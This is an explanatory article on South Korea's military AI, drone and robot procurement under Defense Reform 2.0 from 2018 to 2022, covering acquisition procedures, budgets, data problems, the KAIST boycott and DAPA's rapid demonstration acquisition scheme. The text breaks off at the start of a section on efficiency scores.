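# South Korea's defence AI and drone procurement under Moon Jae-in, 2018–2022

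## Defense Reform 2.0 and how South Korea buys weapons

Defense Reform 2.0 was the military reform plan of Moon Jae-in, president of South Korea from 2017 to 2022. It called for cutting the armed forces from about 600,000 people to 500,000 by 2022 and using artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots to do some of the work those troops had done. The Ministry of National Defense (MND) wrote the plan, and the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) did most of the buying. DAPA is an agency under the ministry that has run weapons purchases and development programmes since 2006.

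### Fewer conscripts, and an old target

All able-bodied South Korean men serve in the military for nearly two years, chiefly to guard against an invasion from the North, but their number was falling each year. Jung's *Defense ministry pushing forward 'smart' reform plan* reported in March 2019 that the ministry expected the supply of recruits to drop by 20,000 to 30,000 in 2023, around the time men born in 2002 would enlist. The government was also shortening the term of service, which shrinks the force further because each conscript fills a post for less time.

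The goal of a smaller, more technical military predated Moon's presidency. President Roh Moo-hyun's government announced the Defense Reform 2020 plan in September 2005, and the National Assembly put it into law in December 2006. Roh believed that earlier reforms had faded because no law required the military to carry them out, according to Kim's *Establishing Defense Technology in the Formation of Defense Reform*. The law provides for regular revisions of the plan, which later governments used to change the troop target. The versions below come from Cha Du-hyeogn (2018), *『국방개혁 2.0』의 의미와 과제* ("The meaning and tasks of Defense Reform 2.0"), a paper for the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul.

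| Year | Plan | President | Troop target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Defense Reform 2020 | Roh Moo-hyun | 500,000 by 2020 |
| 2009 | Revision of Defense Reform 2020 | Lee Myung-bak | 517,000 by 2020 |
| 2012 | Defense Reform 2030 | Lee Myung-bak | 522,000 by 2022 |
| 2014 | Revision of Defense Reform 2030 | Park Geun-hye | 522,000 by 2022 |
| 2018 | Defense Reform 2.0 | Moon Jae-in | 500,000 by 2022 |

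Moon's number was Roh's number, two years late.

The Army took most of the cut. *『국방개혁 2.0』의 정예군* ("The elite force of Defense Reform 2.0") (Yang Uk, 2020) describes a reduction from eight corps and 39 divisions to six corps and 33 divisions by 2025. By October 2020 the Army had dissolved three divisions and merged the two headquarters that used to share the front line. Its strength was to fall to 365,000 in 2022, against North Korean ground forces of about 1.1 million. Each remaining corps took over a larger area and depended on new equipment for the better reconnaissance, mobility and firepower needed to cover it.

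### The plan and its money

Defence Minister Song Young-moo announced Defense Reform 2.0 on 27 July 2018. It covered force structure, management, barracks life and arms procurement. It also included more civilians in senior ministry posts and an earlier transfer of wartime command over South Korean troops from the alliance with the United States to South Korea. The detailed basic plan followed in January 2019.

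Yang Uk sums up that plan in three principles. An "elite" military would be able to take the lead in the country's own defence. A "smart" military would use new technology to make up for scarce resources and prepare for future battlefields; the Ministry of National Defense called this strand smart defence innovation. An "advanced" military would have the conduct and living conditions that the public expected of a developed country. The ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* singled out drones, AI and robots as technologies for the armed forces.

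The ministry budgeted 270.7 trillion won for the five years from 2019 to 2023. Of this, 176.6 trillion would maintain existing forces and 94.1 trillion would pay for new capabilities, whose share of the defence budget was to rise from 32.9% to 36.5%. The plan assumed that defence spending would grow by 7.5% a year. Cha thought this was optimistic, and past growth supported that view. Planners in 2005 had assumed about 9% a year, but actual growth was 6.7% in 2006, between 8.7% and 8.8% in each of the next three years, and about 2% in 2010.

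For a while the Moon government did find the money. Its defence budget proposal for 2019 contained the largest rise in eleven years, 8.2%, and the 2020 budget grew by another 7.4% to 50.2 trillion won, according to Ha and Lee's *Making Defense R&D Open and Innovative* (2020). Cha worried more about later funding, because many of the reform tasks would outlast Moon's single term. South Korea's procurement system is also slow, even when there is enough money.

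### From a request to a weapon

The Army, Navy, Air Force or another military body first requests a new weapon. That body explains why it needs the weapon, which units would operate it and how, and what it must be able to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then check whether the weapon fits how the services plan to fight together, how urgent the request is compared with others, and which older equipment the weapon would replace. If they agree, their chairman signs the requirement decision, a formal ruling that the military needs the weapon, which must be in place before anyone can buy it in quantity.

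The process also sets the "required operational capability", a list of performance figures such as weight, range or speed. The ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* defines these as the levels of function and capability a weapon needs for its intended use, and they later serve as the standard in testing. According to Kim, Jang and Choi (2018), in *A Study on the Innovative Plan for the Weapon System Planning System*, the weapon usually arrives about ten years after the figures are set. This is an insider's account, as the lead author was an army colonel heading a team at DAPA. A new requirement is normally listed first as a long-term need, for delivery in eight to 17 years, and only later moves to the medium-term list, for delivery in three to seven years.

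DAPA then studies the options and decides whether to develop the weapon at home or buy it abroad. During this process, the MND checks the requirement against defence policy and the available money, and the finance ministry commissions a feasibility study before funds enter the budget. If DAPA chooses development, an exploratory phase tests whether the technology works, followed by full development of a prototype. The Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the state weapons laboratory under DAPA, does much of this work. According to Ha and Lee, ADD spent 2.4 trillion of the 3.9 trillion won in the defence research and development budget in 2020.

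The military rejoins the process at the testing stage. The services try the prototype under field conditions, the Joint Chiefs coordinate and review the tests, and the MND decides whether the weapon is fit for combat. Production follows, usually in batches, and a defence acquisition committee approves the plan for each batch.

Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a fighter or a warship has to last 30 years or more and nobody wants to skip the testing. Other delays arise because the MND verifies requirements after the Joint Chiefs have ruled and a programme is under way, so a change can send the programme back to the beginning. Kim and colleagues list a wheeled combat vehicle that lost about three years to such reviews and budget cuts, and a 120mm self-propelled mortar that lost more than four. The reviews did find real problems. Of 35 requirements that the ministry had examined since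 November 2016, 26 needed revision or carried some risk.

The performance figures also cause problems. The officers who write them change posts every few years and tend to look up the best comparable weapon in the world. In a 2011 study that Kim and colleagues cite, 48 of 73 requests named a similar foreign product. The figures are hard to change later, partly because anyone who lowers them invites suspicion. A weapon that misses them fails, and Kim and colleagues complain that a shortfall of 1% can end an entire programme. Their best example, a military bridge that had to span 60 metres, missed by more than that. The developers managed 53 metres, when the world standard was about 55, and the project ended in failure after about 20 billion won had been spent. A more modest target might have produced a usable bridge.

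### The tank that took 19 years

The K2, the Army's main battle tank, went through nearly all of this. According to the encyclopedia article *K2 Black Panther*, its development began in 1995, cost 452.6 billion won and ended in September 2008, when the tank was judged fit for combat. It still could not enter service because the government wanted a Korean power pack (the engine and transmission together), and the engine had repeated problems. According to Tanks Encyclopedia, DAPA conceded in 2011 that at least the first 100 tanks would need a German engine, and the K2 reached the troops only in 2014, 19 years after the 1995 start. Yang Nak-gyu's *K2 Tank to Be Equipped with 'Domestic Heart'* dates the start of development to 2003, which would make it 11 years.

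The difficulties continued after the first deliveries. Yang Nak-gyu writes in *Additional K-2 Tank Acquisition VS Existing Tank Performance Upgrade* that for the second batch of 106 tanks, the Korean engine met the standard but the Korean transmission did not, and production slipped by about three years and five months. DAPA settled on a Korean engine with a foreign transmission. The authorities did not approve a Korean transmission until October 2024, for a fourth batch due by 2028 (The Korea Times, *Korea to use homegrown transmission for K2 tanks*, 2024). Kim and colleagues blame the power pack's delays on the military asking for more than Korean industry could yet do, and too soon.

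The K2 was a difficult case, but long acquisition times were common. In December 2023 the military gave its average acquisition time as 14 years and pledged to halve it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Weapon Acquisition Must Not Remain Just Words*. At that pace, a weapon requested in 2018 would arrive around 2032, ten years after the troops it was meant to replace had left.

Computers become outdated faster than tanks during such a wait. In 2011 members of the National Assembly found that the K9 howitzer, developed in the 1990s, still used a 386- or 486-generation computer, when schoolchildren were using Pentiums. Kim and colleagues note that a generation of weapons technology lasts 10 to 30 years, while one of information technology lasts six months to two years. On those figures, software specified at the start of an ordinary programme is several generations old by the end.

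In 2018 the ministry proposed setting performance figures in stages so that they could keep up with technology. In 2020 DAPA began rapid demonstration acquisition, which bought a few civilian products and let troops try them before any decision on requirements. The ordinary route remained the main one. In a survey reported in *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process for the Military Application* (Jang, 2026), 70.2% of the 58 respondents still rated the ordinary route's response to new commercial technology as insufficient or worse. The sample was small, and 42 of the respondents came from companies, which have an interest in quicker contracts.

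### Two classes of equipment

All of the above applies to weapon systems. South Korean law classes the military's other equipment as force support systems, which include general supplies and other items that troops use but do not fight with. DAPA handles weapon systems, while the MND and its logistics bodies manage force support systems under separate rules. Ha and Lee show the same division in the state's programmes for joint civilian and military development, where DAPA leads on weapons and the MND and the trade ministry lead on force support.

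The division between weapon systems and force support works well enough for rifles and blankets, but badly for software. A program that recognises objects in images might read chest X-rays in a military hospital or pick out vehicles in a drone's video, and both uses could share much of their code. Because the hospital's version is force support and the drone's is part of a weapon system, two organisations buy them by two procedures. At a meeting on smart defence innovation in March 2019, Jeong Kyung-doo, Song's successor as minister, discussed several projects that look closer to force support: virtual reality for training, AI to help allocate budgets, and 3D printing for better-fitting uniforms. A single AI programme for the whole military therefore had to go through both procurement channels.

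The other difficulty is that software needs continual updates, while the weapons procedure assumes a product that passes its tests and goes into production. Jang, in *DAPA's 'Nominal Rapid Acquisition Project'*, complained in 2020 that improving a weapon already in service took five to ten years, much like starting a new one. Secrecy made matters worse for companies outside the defence business. Requirement documents are classified, so a firm usually gets official word of what the military wants only when the tender opens, too late to develop anything new for it.

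### Seventy-two per cent of what?

On 28 September 2020, Defence Minister Suh Wook announced that the ministry had met about 72% of the indicators for the 42 tasks of Defense Reform 2.0 and would meet the rest before Moon left office.

Yang Uk published a reply of sorts a month later. The reorganisation was real, and the military had received F-35A stealth fighters, tanker aircraft and a new class of frigate, but earlier governments had started those equipment programmes. Comparing the official figures for 2006 and 2018, Yang found about 300 more armoured vehicles, 700 more artillery pieces and 40 more missile launchers, but no fundamental change. A ministry can complete a high share of its tasks by merging headquarters and dissolving divisions on schedule, so the 72% figure does not show whether the smaller force is as strong as the larger one.

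More fundamentally, Yang Uk objected that the government had never decided which threats to prioritise. The ministry spoke of defending against threats from every direction, but he answered that no military can stop them all. The government was also promoting a light aircraft carrier without explaining what strategy it served. Members of the National Assembly's defence committee feared the carrier could cost up to 40 trillion won, including its aircraft and escorts.

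Cha had made much the same complaint in September 2018, weeks after the announcement. The plan listed North Korea, "potential" threats and non-military threats without ranking them, although a force built for disasters or terrorism differs from one built to meet an invasion. Cha also could not tell how the military would fight. The aim in a full-scale war could be total victory, recovering lost ground or limiting the damage, and each requires different forces. The Army was promoting new personal equipment for its soldiers under the name Warrior Platform, and Cha wanted to know how those soldiers would work with drones and whether they would be conscripts.

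Cha called the reform's general direction sound and acknowledged that a government cannot publish its war plans, so some of the answers may have existed in secret. Yang Uk found the same gap two years later, long after the basic plan was finished, which makes secrecy a less convincing explanation. The gap also matters for procurement, because a requirement is supposed to start from a threat and a way of meeting it. If nobody has ranked the threats, the Joint Chiefs have little basis for choosing when each service argues for its own weapons.

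Yang Uk said drone technology lagged far behind the plan. No platoon could yet use its own drone to see how large an attack was and where it was coming from, and it might be ten years or more before platoons and squads operated any drones or robots. Drones at the time ran on mobile-phone frequencies, which Yang doubted would remain usable in a war. The services also lacked enough money of their own for field experiments to show what these machines could do.

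## The defence ministry's smart defence programme and AI plans

The Ministry of National Defense looked to its smart defence innovation programme to supply the drones, robots and software that Yang Uk found Army units lacked. In 2019 it formed a task force to run the programme with the services. The programme covered infrastructure, the day-to-day running of the armed forces, and weapons. By 2022, most of what troops had seen of it concerned daily life on base, while AI for combat was still largely being planned or developed in laboratories.

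### Uniforms, training and supply drones

Jung reported that the ministry planned to use drones to carry munitions and to set up a network that would let staff work from mobile devices, in addition to the virtual-reality (VR) training and better-fitting uniforms discussed at the March 2019 plenary meeting.

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense described its progress at the end of 2020 in its white paper, *2020 국방백서* (2020). It was testing 3D scanners that measured recruits at a training centre so that they would get the right size of uniform. It wanted 3D printers mainly to make spare parts that manufacturers had stopped producing.

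The military had made more progress with virtual reality (VR). It had built 12 of a planned 40 modern training centres for reservists and added VR shooting simulators. The 2022 budget included 43 billion won for training technology, of which 22.1 billion was for virtual and augmented reality. But training systems usually count as force support, and research money goes mostly to weapons, so it was harder to develop new training systems than to buy them.

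The ministry wanted the supply drones to reach remote or cut-off units. It was still assessing commercial models before buying any for Army logistics units to test.

### A national strategy and a smart air base

In December 2019 the government published its first national AI strategy, led by the science ministry. In the defence part, it promised a common platform on which all the armed services could build and run AI programs, a data centre to standardise and share their data, and AI to help commanders make decisions. Without a common platform, each service would have to buy its own computers and write similar software. The platform's first version was not ready until the end of 2023, more than a year after Moon left office, according to *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Bae, 2024).

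The Air Force was trying out many of these ideas at the 20th Fighter Wing, which was becoming a "smart unit". Defence Minister Jeong Kyung-doo and Science Minister Choi Ki-young visited the base in June 2020. Jo writes in *Minister of Science and ICT Visits Air Force* that the project aimed to give the commander a live view of the whole base, including operations, staff, supplies and energy use.

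The ministers saw a security system that used drones and intelligent cameras, and remote monitoring of power, weather and vehicles. They also tried self-driving vehicles and a VR flight trainer. Jo gives two examples of systems already in operational use, one for scrambling pilots and one for responding to hostile drones. In December 2021 the ministry was still preparing a trial service of self-driving vehicles at the wing and at the Jinhae naval base, where it hoped they would make up for a shortage of conscript drivers.

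### Dating the AI strategy

The Army acted on AI before the ministry did, opening an AI research centre in its Training and Doctrine Command in 2019. It later drew up an AI plan for 2022 to 2033, but frequent changes of its chief of staff slowed the work.

Sources disagree on the year of the ministry's first AI strategy. Bae, who teaches at the Korea National Defense University, dates it to December 2020, while others date it to 2021. In the white paper, which the minister signed on 31 December 2020, the ministry wrote that it was still drawing up its AI plan. By August 2021 a think-tank paper had listed the strategy's tasks. The strategy could date from December 2020, the earliest date that fits the ministry's account, if the ministry finished it after completing the white paper's text. Bae dates version 2.0 to January 2022.

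The strategy had 13 tasks. The ministry would set up an AI council and a dedicated department, look for uses of AI across the military, and create a faster way to buy it. It would also collect better data, make the services share it, and train specialists. The last task combined stronger cybersecurity with ethical standards for military AI.

DAPA followed in 2021 with a strategy for putting AI into weapons. The ministry could not carry out its plans for such weapons unless DAPA found the money and staff.

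### A committee, then a last strategy

On 28 July 2021 Suh Wook, Jeong's successor, met the military's senior commanders by video link. They agreed to bring AI-based unmanned systems into service quickly and to create a defence science and technology committee under the minister. Yang Nak-gyu's *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring* describes the committee as the highest decision-making body in its field. The Ministry of National Defense's work report that December, *2022년 국방부 업무보고* (2021), lists the other members as five vice-ministerial officials, seven heads of research institutes and three civilian experts, without mentioning the service chiefs.

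The ministry also moved responsibility for bringing AI, drones and robots into service to its Defense Reform Office, and renamed two senior posts there. It renamed a policy division and gave it the job of writing yearly planning guidelines. Much of this was relabelling, but it gave one office the task of speeding up the technology's introduction. Senior officials were to attend a three-day course on future defence at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), the country's leading science university.

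The government's last strategy of this kind came on 23 February 2022, less than three months before Moon's term ended. The defence and science ministries promised 36.9 billion won up to 2025 for military uses of data, networks and AI, according to Yang Nak-gyu's *Apply National Strategic Technology to the Defense Sector*. The 2022 budget alone included 43 billion won for training technology, more than this four-year total. The money was for developing and trying out services, and the ministries also planned to change the rules so that successful trials could spread sooner.

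### What had reached the troops

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense graded its own work for 2020 in its *2020년도 자체평가 결과보고서* (2021). Smart defence innovation got "excellent", the second-highest of seven grades, while improving smart IT services got "somewhat lacking", the fifth. The criteria included planning, punctuality, cooperation and publicity as well as results, so a programme could get a high grade even if it had delivered little equipment.

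The white paper and the December 2021 work report give a better idea of what existed.

| Project | In use, on trial or under construction | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform fitting | 3D scanning trial with recruits | Wider use |
| Medical AI | Chest X-ray trial in military hospitals | More conditions, including brain haemorrhage |
| Remote medicine | Trial with eight military hospitals and a trauma centre, extended during the pandemic | Wider use in emergencies |
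| Ammunition stores | Seven automated stores under construction | Use across the military after 2025 |
| Spare parts | Forecasting model in use | Maintenance based on sensor readings |
| Frontier and coastal surveillance | Radar-and-sound system from a trial purchase | AI surveillance along the frontier and coast |
| Self-driving vehicles | Demonstration at the 20th Fighter Wing | Trial service at two bases |

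The Ministry of National Defense had larger ambitions for combat. It planned one system to combine information from many sensors and share it with command posts in real time, and another to help commanders make decisions. A weapons project to combine images from satellites and reconnaissance aircraft had started in 2019. The decision-support project was still technology research, with no weapon on order.

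### Watching a coast and predicting a breakdown

Guarding the border and the coast takes a lot of soldiers. In 2019 the ministry gave border and coastal posts priority for extra troops, even as the total force shrank, so a machine that could do some of the watching was attractive.

In an AI surveillance system, cameras, radar or microphones pick up a signal. A program trained on labelled examples then estimates whether the signal came from an intruder, an animal or a wave, and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. This saves labour when guards can check the alarms instead of watching every screen, but not if the wind sets off the alarm all night and they have to check constantly or start ignoring it.

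The false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal. In its December 2021 report, the ministry wrote that false alarms had fallen in an AI system that used radar and sound and that DAPA had bought through rapid demonstration acquisition. This is weak evidence of success, because the ministry gave no figure and listed the claim among changes expected in 2022. From 2020, the defence and science ministries were also developing a coastal system to identify ships from the military's existing surveillance data. The February 2022 strategy added cameras that would detect intruders and unusual activity.

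Predictive maintenance was meant to save money and keep more equipment running. Sensors on a ship, vehicle or aircraft record its condition. Software combines this with the repair history and each part's failure rate to estimate how long the part will last. Mechanics can then order a replacement and schedule the repair before the part breaks. The Air Force was especially interested because it buys many of its aircraft abroad, and its logistics data was already in better order than that of the other services.

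The ministry wrote in the white paper that a model for forecasting spare-parts demand was already in use. Bae is more doubtful, arguing that the software needs examples of failed parts and that the military had recorded too few. The model could have been in use and still forecast badly, and the ministry gave no accuracy figure.

### Research before anyone asks

Waiting for a service's request can hold back new technology, because officers are unlikely to request something that nobody has shown to be possible. To address this, DAPA began piloting the Future Challenge scheme in 2018 for technology that the military had not yet decided it required. Successful research could give the services ideas for weapons to request.

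According to the Ministry of National Defense, ADD chose 13 projects by open competition and held technology contests. In 2019 DAPA added a version in which a single programme manager designs the projects, picks the research institutes and supervises them. A law of March 2020 made the scheme permanent. It also allowed research agreements alongside ordinary contracts, and widened the protection for researchers who had worked diligently but failed, so that it covered some weapons development.

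DAPA's larger route was its core technology plan, which it revises every year to prepare technology for future weapons. The 2021–2035 edition covered eight fields:

- reconnaissance using AI and autonomous systems
- command and control
- precision strike
- propulsion and stealth
- manned-unmanned teaming
- soldiers' equipment
- cyber and other protection
- other new technology

DAPA invited proposals in 2021 for projects starting in 2022. The core technology budget was 445.6 billion won, about 34% more than the year before, according to Yang Nak-gyu's *Developing AI Weapon Systems Starting Next Year*. Companies and the state would jointly own the resulting intellectual property, which mattered to civilian firms that wanted to sell the technology elsewhere.

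Some money came through a joint civilian and military programme that began in 1999. *Core Technologies of the 4th Industrial Revolution Applied to Defense Sector* (Jo, 2020) gives the programme's 2020 budget as 177.2 billion won for 195 projects. DAPA paid about half, and the defence ministry only 4.9 billion won. Over the previous five years, 69% of the programme's technology projects had led to practical use, though the paper's examples of finished products are winter uniforms and shoes for sailors.

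### Small sums and a large target

The ministry spent about 190 billion won on AI-related technology from 2017 to 2021, an average of 38 billion a year. Its total research and development budget grew from 2.78 trillion won to 4.33 trillion over the same period. AI therefore received roughly 1% of this budget, although the government had made it central to military reform.

The plan was to raise yearly research spending on AI and unmanned systems to 350 billion won by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The 2030 target is about 26 times the earlier average for AI, but the comparison is rough because the target includes unmanned systems, the ministry publishes no single AI budget, and other ministries also paid for some military AI. Most of the promised increase would be left to later governments, as Cha Du-hyeogn had warned about the reform as a whole.

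### Why projects got stuck

More money would not have solved the data problem. Bae writes that many military AI projects of the early 2020s focused on algorithms, and that the people running them discovered only later how little usable data the military had. Data from the Army's combat training centre, for example, included columns of numbers with no labels showing what they measured.

A Navy project of 2021–22 to develop AI that identifies ships never got as far as training or using the software, because of problems with its data. The Navy had too few photographs of North Korean and other vessels, and the substitute images that the project team made from 3D models were inaccurate. Labelling the data by hand was slow and introduced mistakes. Bae also mentions systems that passed their tests on artificial data and then performed badly on the military's real data.

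Medical AI did better because military hospitals had a large stock of X-rays. Bae counts the software for lung disease and common fractures as the relative success among these projects, though it had little to do with fighting.

Security rules made the shortage worse. The military kept its networks separate from the internet, so anyone analysing its data had to use the software and computers already on those networks. It stored classified records in separate systems, and staff destroyed them when their protection period ended, so they could no longer be used to train AI. There is good reason for secrecy, since leaked data could reveal a weapon's weaknesses. Bae accepts this but proposes opening access in stages, ending with commercial networks that check each user's permission for each piece of data. The ministry issued a directive on managing and using data on 31 December 2021, about a year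 after its first AI strategy.

No one was clearly in charge of AI either. Several bureaus in the ministry worked on it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had no department for it, and DAPA controlled weapons programmes. The new committee could settle disputes at a senior level, but it could not do the work of an office that dealt with data and software every day.

The services also struggled to specify what they wanted from AI. An officer might ask for AI to support a commander's decisions without saying which decisions, what information it would use or how fast it had to work. DAPA could not test a product against such a request, so money tended to go to general technology research rather than systems for troops. The Future Challenge scheme could fund the research, but a service still had to turn the result into a requirement.

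The companies best able to help, Naver, Kakao, Samsung, LG and SK, had little interest because their civilian markets were large, while defence offered small orders and restricted intellectual property. Joint ownership under the core technology plan partly addressed the intellectual property problem, but the market was still small. Smaller AI firms took part, mostly as subcontractors to ADD or established arms companies.

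### The KAIST boycott and human control

KAIST had some of the expertise the military needed, and its involvement caused an international dispute early in 2018. The university had opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, a large South Korean arms company. Local media reported that the centre would work on AI-equipped missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised the protest. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), dated March, researchers from 30 countries pledged to stop working with any part of the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Fortune (2018) reported more than 50 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, and Crowder (2018) reported about 60.

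The letter became public on 4 April. KAIST replied within hours that it had no intention of developing such weapons, Verdict reported. KAIST said the centre would study navigation for large unmanned submarines, training for "smart" aircraft, object recognition and tracking, and AI for command decisions. Walsh, who had been asking about the centre since early March, at first found the answer incomplete. He told Times Higher Education, in *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, that he had been told of four autonomous weapons projects there.

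The signatories soon accepted KAIST's assurance and ended the boycott, as Times Higher Education reported in *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, added the news on 9 April. The researchers had got the promise they asked for, but it covered only KAIST's own work and did not define meaningful control. Software that recognises and tracks objects can help a guard watch a fence or help a weapon choose a target, depending on what the military connects it to.

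The ministry's plans did little to settle that question. The ministry wrote in its 2020 white paper that its AI plan would cover ethics, and the strategy then made ethical standards half of its 13th task. In its December 2021 work report, the ministry described Gaori-X, an unmanned stealth fighter that ADD was developing. It wrote that the aircraft could use AI to get through enemy air defences on its own, strike radars and fight other aircraft. The ministry did not say whether a person would have to approve each attack.

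## Getting drones and unmanned vehicles to troops quickly

Gaori-X was a laboratory project, and the Army wanted smaller machines much sooner. In September 2018 it formed a dronebot combat unit to take charge of its planned unmanned air and ground systems. It also opened a drone training centre and a dronebot research centre that year. The machines were to scout, strike targets and carry supplies in wartime. From 2021 the Army aimed to have dronebot units at every level, including battalions.

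Two years later, Yang Uk found that the unit had barely begun working out how to use them. He forecast that platoons and squads would wait ten years for drones, because Korean arms companies were new to making them and the radio links were vulnerable. The military's new network also had problems. It had begun reaching troops only in 2017, and the military was already replacing its WiBro wireless technology with LTE, the standard behind 4G phones.

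The armed services had 972 commercial drones in April 2020, 691 of them in the Army, according to Kim, Choi and Jin (2021) in *상용드론 확보 및 국방 분야 운영 활성화를 위한 정책제언* ("Policy proposals for acquiring commercial drones and expanding their use in defence"). About 90% were for training and experiments, and about 5% were for guard duty and surveillance. The median price was 6 million won, and fewer than one in five had an encryption module. People in drone units rated the training drones higher than those used for real tasks such as guarding a perimeter, and complained about the latter's batteries and durability. The military had bought all of these drones as force support, and no commercial drone had yet entered service as a weapon system.

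### Try first, decide later

DAPA planned to spend about 2.7 trillion won on drones over roughly ten years from 2020, but developing a drone through the ordinary process took three to seven years. Rapid demonstration acquisition, which was meant to be quicker, put the trial before the requirement decision.

The process began with an open call. A company could propose a product in any of 14 fields, including AI, drones, autonomous systems, virtual reality, cyber security and sensors, if it had a prototype that worked in military conditions. *신속시범획득 대상사업 선정기준에 관한 연구* ("A study on selection criteria for rapid demonstration acquisition projects"; Choi and Byun, 2022) describes three stages of selection followed by a tender. DAPA, the Joint Chiefs and the services first read a short application. A working group that could include ADD and civilian experts then examined a full proposal, and a DAPA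 committee made the final choice. The company that had proposed the product still had to compete for the contract in DAPA's tender.

The winner had six months to deliver. Troops then used the product for about six months, and military testers spent about eight weeks of that time checking its performance (Jeon and Lee, *SWOT 분석을 통한 신속시범획득사업 발전방안 연구* ["A study on improving rapid demonstration acquisition through SWOT analysis"], 2022). Ordinary operational tests usually take nine months and cover three seasons.

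If the trial went well, the service could request the product as a weapon. The Joint Chiefs could class it as an urgent requirement, for delivery within about two years, or as a medium-term one. DAPA would then hold a new tender and aim to deliver within three years of the Joint Chiefs' decision.

The trials had a budget of about 30 billion won a year, roughly 0.06% of defence spending in 2020. DAPA normally capped each project at 5 billion won. In 2022 the scheme's budget rose to 55.2 billion won, but 24.9 billion of that was for buying products after successful trials.

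### Drones, guns and a vehicle

Companies submitted 100 products to the first call in 2020, and DAPA chose four:

- six drones for guarding the coast, for 1.49 billion won
- eight fixed-wing reconnaissance drones that take off vertically, for 2.41 billion
- four small drones for longer-range reconnaissance, for 0.71 billion
- six portable anti-drone guns, for 0.44 billion

DefenseMirror's *New Drones, Anti-Drone Guns for S.Korean Military* (2020) gave the price of these purchases as 30 billion won, but that was the scheme's budget for the whole year. The sums Kim and colleagues list add up to about 5 billion won.

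The second call drew 97 proposals and produced 11 projects, including some armed drones. On 2 December 2020 DAPA announced contracts for a UMAC Air drone carrying a 5.56 mm rifle and for two attack drones made by Darts and LIG Nex1 (Dominguez and Kim, 2020). The Army was to start trying them within three to six months. The same round included the multi-purpose unmanned vehicle, a six-wheeled machine for reconnaissance, carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. DAPA added 15 more projects in 2021, including a hydrogen-powered drone and one that fires grenades.

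### One requirement from 30 projects

Jeon and Lee found that by March 2022 the Joint Chiefs had issued a requirement decision for only one of the 30 projects, the fixed-wing reconnaissance drone. DAPA signed the trial contract in July 2020, the drones arrived in December, and the Army and Marines tried them for six months. The Joint Chiefs made their decision in July 2021 and renamed the drone the "coastal reconnaissance aircraft". The similarly named coastal guard drone was a separate product.

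The figure of one in 30 makes the scheme look worse than it was, because many projects could not have finished by March 2022. DAPA chose half of the projects in 2021, and each had six months for delivery and another six for the trial.

The figures from that December are harder to excuse. Yang Nak-gyu reported in *DAPA Rapid Acquisition Project Ultimately Becomes a 'Delayed Project'* that 16 of the 30 projects had missed the six-month delivery deadline. DAPA expected a high-speed boat to take more than 12 months because it was difficult to build. Attack drones and small reconnaissance-and-strike drones had failed to meet performance standards, and the military had still not received them. The contracts for the first attack drones were two years old by then.

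The services had also turned down five of 12 products, including the coastal guard drone and a thermal rifle sight. A rejection can be a good result, because spending 1.49 billion won to find out that the services do not want a drone costs less than finding out after buying hundreds.

The delays are harder to defend because DAPA had set a deadline suited to products already on the market. Commercial drones often needed new encryption and radio equipment before the military could use them, and Kim and colleagues note that many drone firms had no finished prototype to test. A dissertation at Ajou University, *신속획득 사업선정 평가지표 개발에 관한 연구* ("A study on developing criteria for selecting rapid acquisition projects"), traces part of the problem to the selection criteria. These covered military need, overlap with other programmes and the level of Korean technology, but made it hard to examine radio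 frequencies or operating conditions. DAPA could therefore choose a product before anyone had dealt with the problems most likely to delay it.

### Why a good trial was not enough

The services did not have to request a product, even if it had done well in trials. Companies had proposed the products, often knowing little about what the military wanted because requirement documents were secret. A drone could therefore work as promised and still be of no use to the unit that tried it. Choi and Byun suggest briefing companies on military needs, as far as secrecy allows.

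Some products also overlapped with weapons already on the military's list. The unmanned vehicle resembled a planned unmanned scout vehicle, and the coastal guard drone resembled planned reconnaissance drones for infantry companies. If the Joint Chiefs adopted the trial product, they might pay twice for the same ability or have to rewrite the older requirement. Choi and Byun would allow an overlap if the trial product could arrive at least three years before the planned one, or if the trial could improve a weapon still in development.

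Testing was another bottleneck. Each military tester usually handled one or two projects at a time. Defense Reform 2.0 had made the Army need drones, but its troop cuts also made it hard to add testers. The Army's test group had no department for rapid acquisition and was still working out how to test AI and self-driving systems.

Jeon and Lee propose deciding on the need before the trial starts, so that a product that passes automatically becomes an urgent requirement. Jeon worked for the Army's test group, and they also ask for a new testing department there, so the paper is partly a request for staff. But deciding earlier would fix the main fault, which was that trials began before anyone had committed to a need for the product. It would also lower another risk they raise, that the military might buy something unnecessary just because it passed a trial.

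### How the United States does it

American rules already work largely in this order. Under the Middle Tier of Acquisition route, a service first gets approval for the need, and a company then has two to five years to develop, test and deliver a prototype. The tests are thorough enough to support full use by troops. If the company won the prototype contract in a competition and the project succeeds, the military can order production from it without another tender.

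South Korea's scheme covered only finished products from domestic companies, and its trials tested fewer things. DAPA could not give the follow-on order directly to the company whose product had been tested. In August 2021 the National Assembly's research service advised choosing products that the Joint Chiefs already wanted. The Assembly's proposals also included giving the company that supplied the tested product a direct contract, or at least extra points in the next tender.

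Under the American approach, the government commits itself before troops have tried the product, which makes it harder to back out. The company also has less reason to keep its price down, because it knows it will get the production order. South Korea's second tender guarded against these problems, but it slowed the quick route and gave companies less reason to take part.

### What an efficiency score measures

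Bae Young-min of Kyungnam University (2023; not the Bae who wrote about military data) tried to work out which trials had used their resources well, in *DEA를 활용한 신속시범획득 사업에 대한 운영 효율성 분석 연구* ("An analysis of the operational efficiency of rapid demonstration acquisition using DEA"). The study covers 14 projects with finished evaluations, with cost and development time as inputs and the satisfaction of the troops who used the product as the output. For security reasons, Bae rescaled the figures so that the highest value in each column is 1.

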